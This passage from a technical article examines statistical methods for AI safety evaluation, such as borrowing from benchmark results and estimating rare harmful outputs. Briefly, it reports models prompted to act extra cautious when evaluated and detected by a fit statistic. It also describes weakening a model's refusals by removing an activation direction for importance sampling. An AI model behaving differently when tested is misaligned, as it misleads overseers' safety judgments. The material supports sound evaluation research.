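With one external set and 100 internal prompts, the data barely change the estimate of a₀. The probability of finding exactly 5 harmful responses internally is 8.0% if a₀ is 0.1 and 8.9% if it is 1. If an evaluator starts by treating all values of a₀ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the mean moves only from 0.50 to about 0.52. The external results then count as more than 500 prompts, even though the observed internal and external rates differ by three percentage points.

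Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026), in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, found the same thing in clinical data. They reanalysed a trial of secukinumab, a drug for a form of spinal arthritis, that had only six control patients, and used eight earlier control groups as external data. The estimated powers stayed close to 0.5, the centre of their prior, for all eight groups, including one with a response rate of 11.5%, compared with 24.8% for the eight combined.

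### Hierarchical models and the meta-analytic predictive prior

A hierarchical model replaces the power with a quantity that is easier to interpret, the standard deviation σ. The model assumes that each set of results has its own true rate, drawn from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When σ is small, the true rates are similar and the external results strongly influence the estimate of the internal rate, but when σ is large, they provide little information about it.

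To build a meta-analytic predictive (MAP) prior, the evaluator fits this model to the external sets alone and predicts the rate in a new set. The evaluator then uses that prediction as the prior for the internal rate. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, point out that this two-step method gives the same answer as fitting the model to all the sets together. Working in two steps also lets the evaluator publish the prior before running the internal evaluation.

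With one external set and a known σ, the MAP prior is centred on the external rate and has a variance of v_ext + 2σ². The 2 is there because both sets vary around the common mean. Röver and Friede show that this is identical to a power prior with

$$a_0=\frac{1}{1+2\sigma^2/v_{ext}}.$$

The table applies the formula to the external set with 80 harmful responses, using normal approximations and the observed rates for the variances.

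| Spread σ (points) | Equivalent power | External set counts as | Estimated internal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 prompts | 7.6% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 269 prompts | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 84 prompts | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0.015 | 15 prompts | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 4 prompts | 5.1% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured a spread of about 10 points when they changed only the prompts, although their models had much higher harm rates. At that spread, the combined estimate is almost the same as the internal one.

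### Why a few sets can't measure the spread

One external set contains no information about σ, because a single rate can't show how much rates vary. Röver and Friede show that with a flat prior for μ, the posterior for σ equals its prior. Until the internal results arrive, the evaluator's assumption about the spread therefore determines how much the model borrows from that set, and the internal results add only one noisy comparison.

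Two or three external sets are hardly better. Suppose three sets, each large enough that random error is negligible, have harm rates of 3%, 5% and 7%. Their standard deviation is 2 points, but a 95% interval for σ runs from 1.0 to 12.6 points. If σ is at the lower end, the three sets together provide as much information as about 330 internal prompts. If it is at the upper end, they provide as much as two. With only two sets, the upper end of the interval is 32 times the observed standard deviation. An evaluator would need about 20 sets to estimate σ to within a factor of 1.5, and few will have that many with the same definition of harm, model and test conditions.

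Röver and Friede give a medical example of how much the assumption matters. A trial of the drug ramipril in children with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease, had only 20 patients, so its researchers added observational data on 70 others. The two sources agreed closely, with hazard ratios of 0.51 and 0.53 (a ratio below 1 favours the drug). The researchers used a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, for the spread between the sources' log hazard ratios. With a prior scale of 0.5, the 70 outside patients counted as about 26. They would have counted as 46 with a scale of 0.25 and as 13 with a scale of 1.

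Combining the trial with external data gave a hazard ratio of 0.52, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.39, compared with 0.12 to 2.20 for the trial alone. Röver and Friede calculate that a similar gain in precision would have required 24 more trial patients. That gain is useful in a disease where recruitment is so hard, but its size depended partly on the chosen scale.

A MAP prior partly protects the evaluator from a very large mismatch between the internal and external rates. Because σ is uncertain, the prior has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so internal results far from the external rate can outweigh it. This protection is weak when the evaluator has 100 prompts and the rates differ by a few percentage points.

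### The robust mixture prior

The robust MAP prior adds a more explicit safeguard. It mixes the prior based on external results, with a weight w, and a vague prior, with the remaining weight. After the internal evaluation, the weight on the external prior becomes

$$\tilde w=\frac{w\,m_{ext}}{w\,m_{ext}+(1-w)\,m_{vague}},$$

where m_ext and m_vague are the probabilities that the two priors gave to the internal result before anyone saw it. The external prior gains weight if it predicted the result better than the vague one did.

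Suppose a flat vague prior and an external prior that counts all 1,000 external results in full each start with a weight of 0.5. The flat prior treats every number of harmful responses from 0 to 100 as equally likely, so it gives the observed 5 harmful responses a probability of 1/101, or 0.99%. If 80 of the external responses are harmful, the external prior gives the same observation a probability of 8.9%, and its weight rises to 8.9/(8.9 + 0.99) = 0.90. If 150 are harmful, that probability is only 0.15%, and the weight falls to 0.13.

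| External harm rate | Updated weight on the external prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 5.1% |
| 8% | 0.90 | 7.6% |
| 10% | 0.78 | 8.8% |
| 12% | 0.54 | 8.9% |
| 15% | 0.13 | 7.0% |
| 20% | 0.003 | 5.9% |

The mixture fails to detect moderate conflict between the external and internal results. An external rate of 8% is three points above the internal one, and if the true rates differ by that much, simple pooling does more harm than good. The mixture still treats the result as evidence of agreement and gives an estimate close to full pooling. Even at 12%, nearly three standard errors away, the external prior keeps more than half the weight. The posterior mean is furthest from the internal-only 5.9% when the external rate is around 10% to 12%, and returns to it only when the mismatch is obvious.

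An external rate that is too low is the more dangerous mismatch for a safety decision. The internal results alone, with a flat prior, give a 17% probability that the harm rate exceeds the developer's 8% limit. Adding external results with a 2% rate lowers this probability to 3%. A developer who releases any model with less than a 5% probability of exceeding the limit would then release this one because of external results whose rate is less than half the internal rate.

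Part of the problem is that the flat prior favours borrowing, although it looks neutral. It gives most of its probability to harm rates between 20% and 100%, which nobody expected, so it predicts the internal result worse than almost any external prior centred near the right rate. If the evaluator is confident that the rate is below 20% and replaces the flat prior with one spread evenly from 0% to 20%, the weight on the external prior is 0.64 for an external rate of 8% and 0.47 for 2%. In the 2% case, the probability that the harm rate exceeds the limit rises from 3% to 9%, so the developer would not release the model.

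The self-adapting mixture prior is designed to detect smaller conflicts. It sets the starting weight by comparing how likely the internal result is if the rates match with how likely it is if they differ by a margin that matters in practice. With an external rate of 8% and a margin of three percentage points, the starting weight is 0.33 instead of 0.5, but with a flat vague prior the updated weight is still 0.82. The method also uses the internal results twice, to set the prior and to update it.

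An interval from a mixture prior can be wider than the interval from internal data alone. When the external rate is 15%, the 95% interval runs from 2.3% to 15.1%, compared with 2.2% to 11.2% without borrowing, because the prior near 15% keeps 13% of the weight.

### Commensurate priors and discounting single results

A commensurate prior centres the internal rate on the external one and estimates the spread around it. For harm rates, the evaluator would usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of θ/(1 − θ). The internal log-odds follow a normal distribution centred on the external log-odds, and the precision of that distribution (one divided by its variance) controls how much the internal estimate borrows from the external results.

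The tutorial by Chen and colleagues gives this precision a prior that combines a spike near 200, which encourages strong borrowing, with a roughly uniform part from 0 to 3, which encourages little. For an external rate of 8%, a precision of 200 means assuming that the internal rate is probably between 7.5% and 8.5%, while a precision of 1 allows a range from about 3% to 19%. The tutorial presents these settings as general defaults that users should examine for each problem. An evaluator with one external set should follow that advice, because the data will provide little evidence about which part of the prior is right.

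The priors so far all discount an external set as a whole. The latent exchangeability prior instead treats the set as a mixture of several groups, only one of which shares the internal rate, and estimates how likely each result is to belong to that group. It could suit a benchmark with some comparable prompts and some easy ones, but it needs informative covariates. Without them, the groups can't be identified from the yes-or-no verdicts, because a mixture of prompts with rates of 2% and 14% produces the same kind of data as a set with one rate in between. In a simulation by Campbell and Gustafson, cited in the tutorial, the benefit of this prior disappeared as the total number of external patients grew while the number of comparable ones stayed fixed.

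Chen and colleagues recommend matching on recorded features before applying any of these priors. In their HIV example, matching reduced 822 external patients to 103. The discount then only has to allow for differences that matching can't correct, such as outcome drift.

### Different methods borrow very different amounts

The amount borrowed can depend more on the method than on the data. Ohigashi and colleagues applied eight borrowing methods to the secukinumab trial, which had 513 external control patients. All eight gave broadly similar estimates of the drug's benefit, but the amount borrowed, measured as the increase in the precision of the control rate, ranged from the equivalent of 27 patients to 269. In an Alzheimer's trial with 55 controls and five earlier control groups, it ranged from 9 to 259. The ordinary MAP prior borrowed least in that trial, and a method that sorts studies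 into clusters borrowed most.

The similar estimates are less reassuring for an evaluator than they look. In the secukinumab trial, 61% of treated patients responded, compared with 17% of the six controls and 25% of the external ones, so uncertainty about the control rate hardly affected the conclusion. When an evaluator measures a single harm rate near a limit, similar uncertainty could change the conclusion.

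Ohigashi and colleagues recommend reporting the amount borrowed along with the estimate, and each source's contribution where the method provides it. But the amount borrowed measures only precision, so it can't show whether borrowing helped.

### What AI evaluators already pool

Hierarchical models have been used in AI evaluation, but the published examples mostly share information within one evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting these models. In one example, the team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model pools the two domains, so a low score in one slightly lowers the estimate for the other. A second example also pools results across the benchmarks within each domain and across the two language models tested. The team ran all of these tests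 itself, so none of the data are external.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 results per group, where it gives more stable estimates than separate analyses. That stability depends on how much the model assumes the groups differ. In the first example, the prior for the spread between domains is half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, one fifth of that in the Alport trial. Because there were thousands of questions, this narrow prior did not visibly distort the estimates, which stayed far apart at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning.

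Using the same prior to combine 100 internal prompts with a benchmark would be risky. A spread of 0.1 in log-odds corresponds to about half a percentage point at a 5% harm rate. With 5 harmful responses in 100 internally and 80 in 1,000 externally, the prior would move the estimate from 5% to about 7.5%, nearly as far as pooling would. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, which is fair for large samples but not for 100 prompts.

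Their third example is closer to the expensive agent tasks for which borrowing would be most useful. Four language models attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, usually ten times each at a given setting. Most tasks either always succeeded or always failed, so the team used a hierarchical model, which gives each task its own success rate and pools information across tasks, difficulty levels and language models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that such models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a method that resamples whole groups of results. It adds that hierarchical models are still rarely used in AI evaluation. The AI Security Institute has also proposed using related statistical models to estimate a judge's biases and the tested model's performance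 together.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton et al., 2026) pools prompts with similar wording within one benchmark. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clusters prompts whose embeddings are close. The method gives all prompts in a cluster the same success rate and uses the data to help determine the number of clusters. On four security tests of two small models, this reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%. Treating the prompts as independent had overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

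The method could help with repeated templates in public prompt sets, especially when nobody recorded which prompts share a template. But it calculates the overall rate as a plain average over clusters, so a cluster of two prompts counts as much as a cluster of fifty. In one test, this changed the attack success rate from 31% to about 26%. An evaluator would have to weight each cluster by its share of the target distribution to keep the original estimand. The method's intervals also cover only uncertainty about the clusters in the test, so they are too narrow for conclusions about new kinds of prompt.

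*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to decide when an evaluation has enough data. The model pools questions within each combination of language model and task, and testing stops once the interval for the average is narrow enough, by default under 5 points. In nine validation runs of about 2,000 trials each, this would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.6 points on average. Pilditch assumes exchangeability within each combination and recommends presenting the questions in random order. If the estimated rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, so that testing doesn't end before rare events can appear. Stopping early on the easy questions is another way for an evaluator to free up resources for more internal prompts without borrowing external results.

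The example most directly relevant to safety comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models on five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the three core tasks, too few for a precise comparison.

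After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model that pooled the five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and conclude that effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. Like a MAP prior, this estimate is a prediction for a new task based on the observed ones, and another laboratory could in principle use it as a prior for its own trial.

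That laboratory would have to allow for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five tasks. Even if the trial had measured the effect on each task perfectly, the true spread could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed spread. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore depends partly on the prior for the spread and on the assumption that a new task resembles these five.

### Item response models

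A hierarchical model can estimate that two sets differ, but it can't tell whether a set's low harm rate comes from easy prompts or a safe model. Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, separate the two by using results from many models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use the common two-parameter version:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ is safe on prompt } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(s_m-b_j)}}.$$

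Here s_m is the model's underlying level of safety, and b_j is the prompt's difficulty, the safety level at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination a_j controls how sharply the chance of a safe response changes as s_m rises.

If two prompt sets share a scale, the evaluator can use a result on one to predict the result on the other. Suppose all prompts have a discrimination of 1 and the target model responds harmfully to 5% of the external ones. Its safety level is then 2.94 units above their difficulty. If the internal prompts are half a unit harder, the model's safety level is 2.44 units above their difficulty, and the predicted internal harm rate is 8.0%. The prediction also depends heavily on discrimination. If the internal prompts had a discrimination of 2, the predicted rate would be 0.7%.

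To put both sets on one scale, the evaluator needs a group of reference models that have answered both, preferably with the same judge scoring the answers. The two sets must also measure the same underlying trait. Their harm rates can differ, because the difficulty parameters account for a constant gap. A high correlation between benchmarks is therefore more useful here than for pooling.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that no single trait explains the results. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation in estimated levels, and three accounted for 77%. Levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so linking those two looks promising. AdvBench, which also consists of harmful requests, belonged to a different factor. Do-Not-Answer, another refusal benchmark, shared a factor with the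 truthfulness test TruthfulQA, and that factor was almost unrelated to refusal.

Some of the apparent traits may simply be differences between judges. The researchers scored each benchmark with the judge its creators prescribed, and the three groups coincide with three kinds of scoring. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the refusal group, a search for set phrases scored both benchmarks in AdvBench's group, and smaller automated scorers handled the truthfulness group. An evaluator could check this explanation by rescoring all the responses with one judge.

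In the main analysis, the team also fitted each benchmark separately, so a difficulty of 1 on HarmBench doesn't mean the same as a difficulty of 1 on SORRY-Bench. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) likewise fitted six benchmarks one at a time in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They consider it ill-posed to validate one safety benchmark against another, because the benchmarks target different harms rather than one competence. Researchers have already linked benchmarks for capabilities, where a common trait is more plausible. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, puts about 40 benchmarks on one scale, as Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in a forum post summarising their study.

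Both studies of safety benchmarks use item response models mainly to shorten tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a model's answers to about ten well-chosen prompts predicted its full score on some benchmarks with 18% to 34% lower error than its answers to ten random prompts. These predictions are useful for tracking a model during training, but not precise enough for a decision near a limit. Their fixed 25-prompt test of refusal had a typical error of 4.7 points, more than twice the standard error of the 100 internal prompts in the running example. Spagliardi and colleagues emphasise rankings, and found that item response models could separate AI models whose scores were all near the maximum. On one set of red-team prompts, 67 of 77 AI models were safe more than 95% of the time, but their estimated levels ranged from 1.2 to 6.1.

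Such estimates depend on enough reference models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted AdvBench to each, the 25 most discriminating prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. In the forum post, the researchers warn that future models and new settings will need their own calibration. This warning applies directly to an evaluator testing a new model, who has to extrapolate from the reference models.

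The evaluator can at least check whether the target model responds like the reference models. A person-fit statistic measures how surprising a model's pattern of answers is given its estimated safety level, for example if it fails easy prompts and passes hard ones. In Fonseca Rivera's tests, researchers told models to be especially cautious on some prompts because of an evaluation. The statistic flagged at least 90% of these runs, with a false-positive rate of 10%. When models were cautious on every prompt, it flagged only 35% of runs, because the models looked like ordinary ones with a higher safety level. The check could therefore reveal that a model had learned some leaked prompts, but it would often miss a model that behaved better throughout the test.

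Cost is another obstacle to linking expensive evaluations. Running 20 reference models on the 100 internal agent tasks would take 2,000 runs. At $30 each, these would cost $60,000, twice as much as 1,000 new runs of the target model. Linking makes financial sense only if several laboratories share the internal tasks and have already run them on many of the same models.

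## When harm is rare or absent in the internal sample

The running example has only five harmful responses among its 100 internal results, and an evaluation of a safer model may well have none. Some methods for selecting external results go wrong with so few harmful responses. The papers on these methods contain little warning of this, because most of their tests use outcomes that are continuous, such as blood sugar or earnings, or common, such as surviving three years.

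### Influence ranking picks the safe results

The influence method ranks external results by how much each would change the internal outcome model, then borrows the K with the least influence, choosing K by estimated mean squared error. Yang and colleagues test it on continuous outcomes, not yes-or-no verdicts, but its behaviour in the running example is easy to work out.

If the outcome model predicts a 5% chance of harm for every prompt, a harmful result scores 19 times as high as a safe one. So if 50 of the 1,000 external results are harmful, all 950 safe ones rank ahead of them. Adding the harm category to the model doesn't help. If 1 of 30 responses to fraud prompts and 4 of 70 responses to cybercrime prompts are harmful, safe results score 0.43 for fraud and 1.23 for cybercrime, while harmful ones score 12.5 and 20.3.

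With a continuous outcome, this kind of ranking drops values both far above and far below the prediction, so the average of the rest stays roughly right. A verdict has only two values, and when harm is rare, "safe" is the one closer to the prediction.

As K grows, the estimated error first falls, because a few extra safe results reduce the variance. It reaches a local minimum at K = 19, where the combined rate is 5 in 119, or 4.2%, then rises until the set starts to include harmful results. The error is lowest when the set includes all 1,000 results and the rate is back at 5%. A full search therefore gives the right answer when the two rates match exactly. But an evaluator who capped borrowing at 500 results, to stop the external set from dominating, would borrow 19 safe ones and report 4.2%.

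The next table gives the outcome of a full search for other external rates, again with 5 harmful responses in 100 internally.

| Harmful among 1,000 external results | Results borrowed | Reported rate | Reported standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 safe | 4.2% | 1.8 |
| 30 | All 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.5 |
| 50 | All 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.7 |
| 80 | 920 safe, 48 harmful | 5.0% | 0.7 |
| 150 | 850 safe, 44 harmful | 4.9% | 0.7 |

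The last two rows are the most worrying because, when the external rate is higher than the internal one, the method discards harmful external results until the rates agree, then reports the internal rate with less than a third of its real standard error. Suppose the true internal rate is 8%, the same as the external rate. The internal evaluation would find five or fewer harmful responses 18% of the time. If it found five, the method would drop 32 of the 80 harmful external results and report an interval from 3.7% to 6.3%. That whole interval is below the developer's 8% limit, so external results that correctly indicated a rate of 8% would help to clear the model.

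Other methods that weight each result by its own outcome have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues compare their method with a version of the power prior that weights each external patient by a p-value, roughly the probability of an outcome at least as unlikely as that patient's. With a predicted harm rate of 5%, a safe result would get a weight of 1 and a harmful one a weight of 0.05. This weighting would reduce an external set's harm rate from 5% to 0.3%.

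### Comparing harmful results with harmful results

For yes-or-no outcomes, conformal selection can score an external result by the distance from its prompt to the nearest internal training prompt with the same verdict. In its plain form, this score is also biased against harmful results. Only two or three of the internal training prompts will have a harmful verdict, so the nearest one is usually far away. A harmful external result will therefore tend to rank as unusual among the calibration results, which are nearly all safe, even if it is comparable to the internal data.

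This is why Liu and colleagues rank each result only among calibration results with the same verdict. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) similarly calibrates only on cases with one of the two labels in classification, to strengthen its guarantee on false discoveries.

With only five harmful internal responses, the method has very few to rank a harmful external result against. If three of them fall in the calibration half, the smallest p-value that a harmful external result can get is 1/4. At a threshold of 0.2, the method would drop about 18% of comparable safe results and none of the harmful ones, which would raise the harmful rate among the borrowed results from 5% to 6.1%. Zhu and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which would use all five harmful responses. That reduces the distortion, but the p-value still can't fall below 1/6, so at any lower threshold the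 method again drops only safe results. The problem doesn't arise in their lung cancer example, where 124 of the 168 trial controls survived for three years and 44 did not.

A safer approach is to select external results by their features, without looking at the verdicts. For example, before borrowing any data, Zhu and colleagues exclude external patients whose age or tumour size is outside the trial's range, then match each of the 335 trial patients to the most similar external patient. If external and internal prompts with the same features have the same harm rate, this kind of selection can't bias the estimate for any type of prompt, however rare harm is.

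Matching can't detect outcome drift, however. In the matched lung cancer data, 68% of the external patients survived, compared with 74% of the trial controls. The gap is 1.4 standard errors, so it could be drift or chance. An evaluator can look for drift by comparing harm rates for whole groups of prompts, as the adaptive lasso does. Keeping or dropping a whole group doesn't change the share of harmful results within it, so the evaluator avoids creating a false match by removing harmful results one at a time. With five harmful internal responses, though, the comparison will detect only very large differences.

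### No harmful responses in 100

If the internal evaluation finds no harmful responses, the outcome model predicts 0% and fits perfectly. Every influence score is then zero, so all external results tie, whether harmful or not. Conformal selection has no harmful internal prompt to measure distances from. If the software treats the missing distance as infinite, the plain version drops every harmful external result, while the same-verdict version keeps them all because it has nothing to rank them against.

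The usual variance estimate, θ(1 − θ)/n, also fails when the observed rate is zero. It equals zero, so the internal estimate appears to have no error and borrowing appears to have no possible benefit. The selection rule then gives a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of 0. The gradual weighting described earlier also gives the external results no weight when the estimated internal variance is zero.

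A common fix is to smooth the internal result by adding a small imaginary count of harmful and safe responses. The table shows gradual weighting applied to an internal result of 0 in 100 and an external result of 10 in 1,000.

| Responses added | Internal estimate | Standard error (points) | Weight on external results | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Half a harmful one and half a safe one | 0.5% | 0.7 | 58% | 0.8% |
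| One harmful and one safe | 1.0% | 1.0 | 90% | 1.0% |

Both repairs are standard. The first corresponds to the Jeffreys prior and the second to a flat prior. Either is better than a standard error of zero, but half an imaginary response moves the external weight from 58% to 90%. The evaluator should therefore choose the smoothing before seeing the results, and shouldn't present the resulting weight as determined by the data.

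An upper limit needs no smoothing. A model with harm rate θ gives no harmful responses in n independent prompts with probability (1 − θ)^n. The exact one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$\theta_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 0 in 100, the limit is 2.95%. If 1,000 external results are also all safe, pooling lowers it to 0.27%.

Almost all of that improvement depends on exchangeability. A model with a true internal rate of 1% would give no harmful responses in 100 prompts 37% of the time, so the internal evaluation can't rule out a rate nearly four times the pooled limit. Comparing the two samples can't reveal a difference in their true rates, because both observed rates are zero. If the true rates are 1% internally and 0.1% externally, neither sample will contain a harmful response 13% of the time, and the evaluator will report a limit that is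 far too low.

The evaluator can make the assumption explicit by choosing a number c and assuming that the internal rate is at most c times the external one. An internal rate of θ then implies an external rate of at least θ/c, and the probability that both samples are clean is at most

$$(1-\theta)^{100}\left(1-\frac{\theta}{c}\right)^{1000}.$$

Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit. At low rates, the 1,000 external results are worth about 1,000/c internal prompts.

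| Largest plausible ratio of internal to external rate | Worth of the external results | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 prompts | 0.27% |
| 2 | 500 prompts | 0.50% |
| 5 | 200 prompts | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100 prompts | 1.5% |
| 100 | 10 prompts | 2.7% |

A tenfold ratio is plausible, since two judges with the same instructions differed by that much on one model's harmful compliance, as described earlier. Even at that ratio, the external results still halve the limit, though this is a much smaller improvement than the pooled figure implies. If the judge also misses half of all harmful responses in both sets, every limit in the table roughly doubles, because a clean result limits only the rate of responses that the judge would flag.

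### What a clean result can prove

An upper limit shows which rates are hard to reconcile with a clean result. Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* asks a different question: how far should a clean result change someone's beliefs? The paper compares two possible harm rates, an unacceptable rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

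$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the earlier odds of the unacceptable rate by this ratio gives the new odds. If 100 prompts produce no harmful responses, the ratio is 0.60 for an unacceptable rate of 1% and an alternative of 0.5%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 38% chance. Even if the alternative were a model that never responds harmfully, the ratio would fall only to 0.37.

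Pooling the internal results with 1,000 external results that show no harm cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 255. The internal results account for a factor of only 1.7, and the rest depends on the assumption that the external prompts are as likely to produce harm as the internal ones.

Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts an evaluator needs when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

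| Aim | Unacceptable rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the unacceptable rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance of a clean result at that rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to 1/p_u. Public benchmarks with a few hundred prompts can therefore provide fairly strong evidence about common harms but almost none about very rare ones. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 requests 59% of the time. An evaluator with a budget of 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds of a rate below about 0.0014%.

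The evaluator needs stronger evidence of safety the worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds of the unacceptable rate were O before testing, Kaur's rule allows release only when the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O). Starting from even odds, 100 clean prompts justify release only if L is below about 1.7. If L is 100, the evaluator needs 915 clean prompts to have enough evidence against a 1% rate to release the model.

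One harmful response can be weaker evidence against a model than a clean result is in its favour. In the 100-prompt comparison of 1% with 0.5%, one harmful response would give a likelihood ratio of 1.21, which favours the 1% rate less strongly than the 0.60 from a clean result favours the 0.5% rate. With 520 prompts, a single harmful response would favour the lower rate, since a 1% rate would usually produce about five.

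All these figures assume independent prompts. Kaur points out that repeated templates always make a clean result more likely at a given harm rate. Suppose the 100 internal prompts come from ten templates with ten variants each, and the templates are drawn at random from a large pool in which one in ten elicits harm half the time and the others never do. The average harm rate is 5%, but the evaluation would find no harm 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for 100 independent prompts.

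The external prompts may also miss the situations in which the model causes harm. Kaur notes that finding no harm on one distribution of prompts doesn't limit the harm rate on another unless something links the two. The paper compares AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and finds that the benchmark prompts resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

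Improving the attacks can be more efficient than adding prompts. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of nine. About 440 clean prompts would provide the same evidence when comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur's success rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain because the evaluator would need a model known to be unsafe and, harder still, one known to be acceptable.

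### Estimating small probabilities on the target model

The sample sizes above apply when an evaluator takes ordinary responses from the model and counts the harmful ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses importance sampling, in which the evaluator deliberately makes harm more frequent and then corrects the estimate for the increase. All the information comes from the target model, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about external results.

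The first step is to build an unsafe version of the model. Angell and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that separates them, and partly remove it, which weakens the model's tendency to refuse. They then draw k responses x_i from the unsafe version, judge each one, and calculate

$$\hat Q=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

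where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the target model and the unsafe version give to that exact response.

For example, suppose 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely as the target model to produce each of those 100. The target model's estimated rate of harm is then 100/(500 × 2,000), or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 responses sampled from the target model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

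The weakness of this method is that a single large weight p/q can account for much of the estimate. If one of those 100 responses were only 20 times as likely under the unsafe version, it would add as much to the estimate as the other 99 combined. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe version close to the target. They can blend the two models' probabilities at each word, or use the unsafe version for only the first few words and the target model for the rest. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

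In one study, five small open models received 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. With a single response per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer, so a request that gets a harmless answer once often still has a small chance of getting a harmful one. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from about 500 samples.

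The evidence is weakest for the rarest harms. When the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary responses used as the reference contain one harmful response on average. If one is harmful, the exact 95% interval for the probability runs from 0.0003% to 0.056%, so agreement with the reference isn't a strict test. The main comparison also left out requests with no harmful responses in the reference.

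In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) provide a stricter test, with more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. Their method trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, and it needs no examples of the event to start. For one family of events with probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, a small 2019 model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters, and the events in the efficiency comparison concern which words appear in the text, which is much easier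 to check than harm.

A third method uses only responses from the target model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause many responses at intervals and sort the unfinished texts into groups by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They copy texts in sparse groups that seem likely to turn harmful and remove some from crowded groups. Each group keeps its total weight, so if one text becomes ten, each copy counts a tenth as much. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses, and it is right on average even if the sorting is poor.

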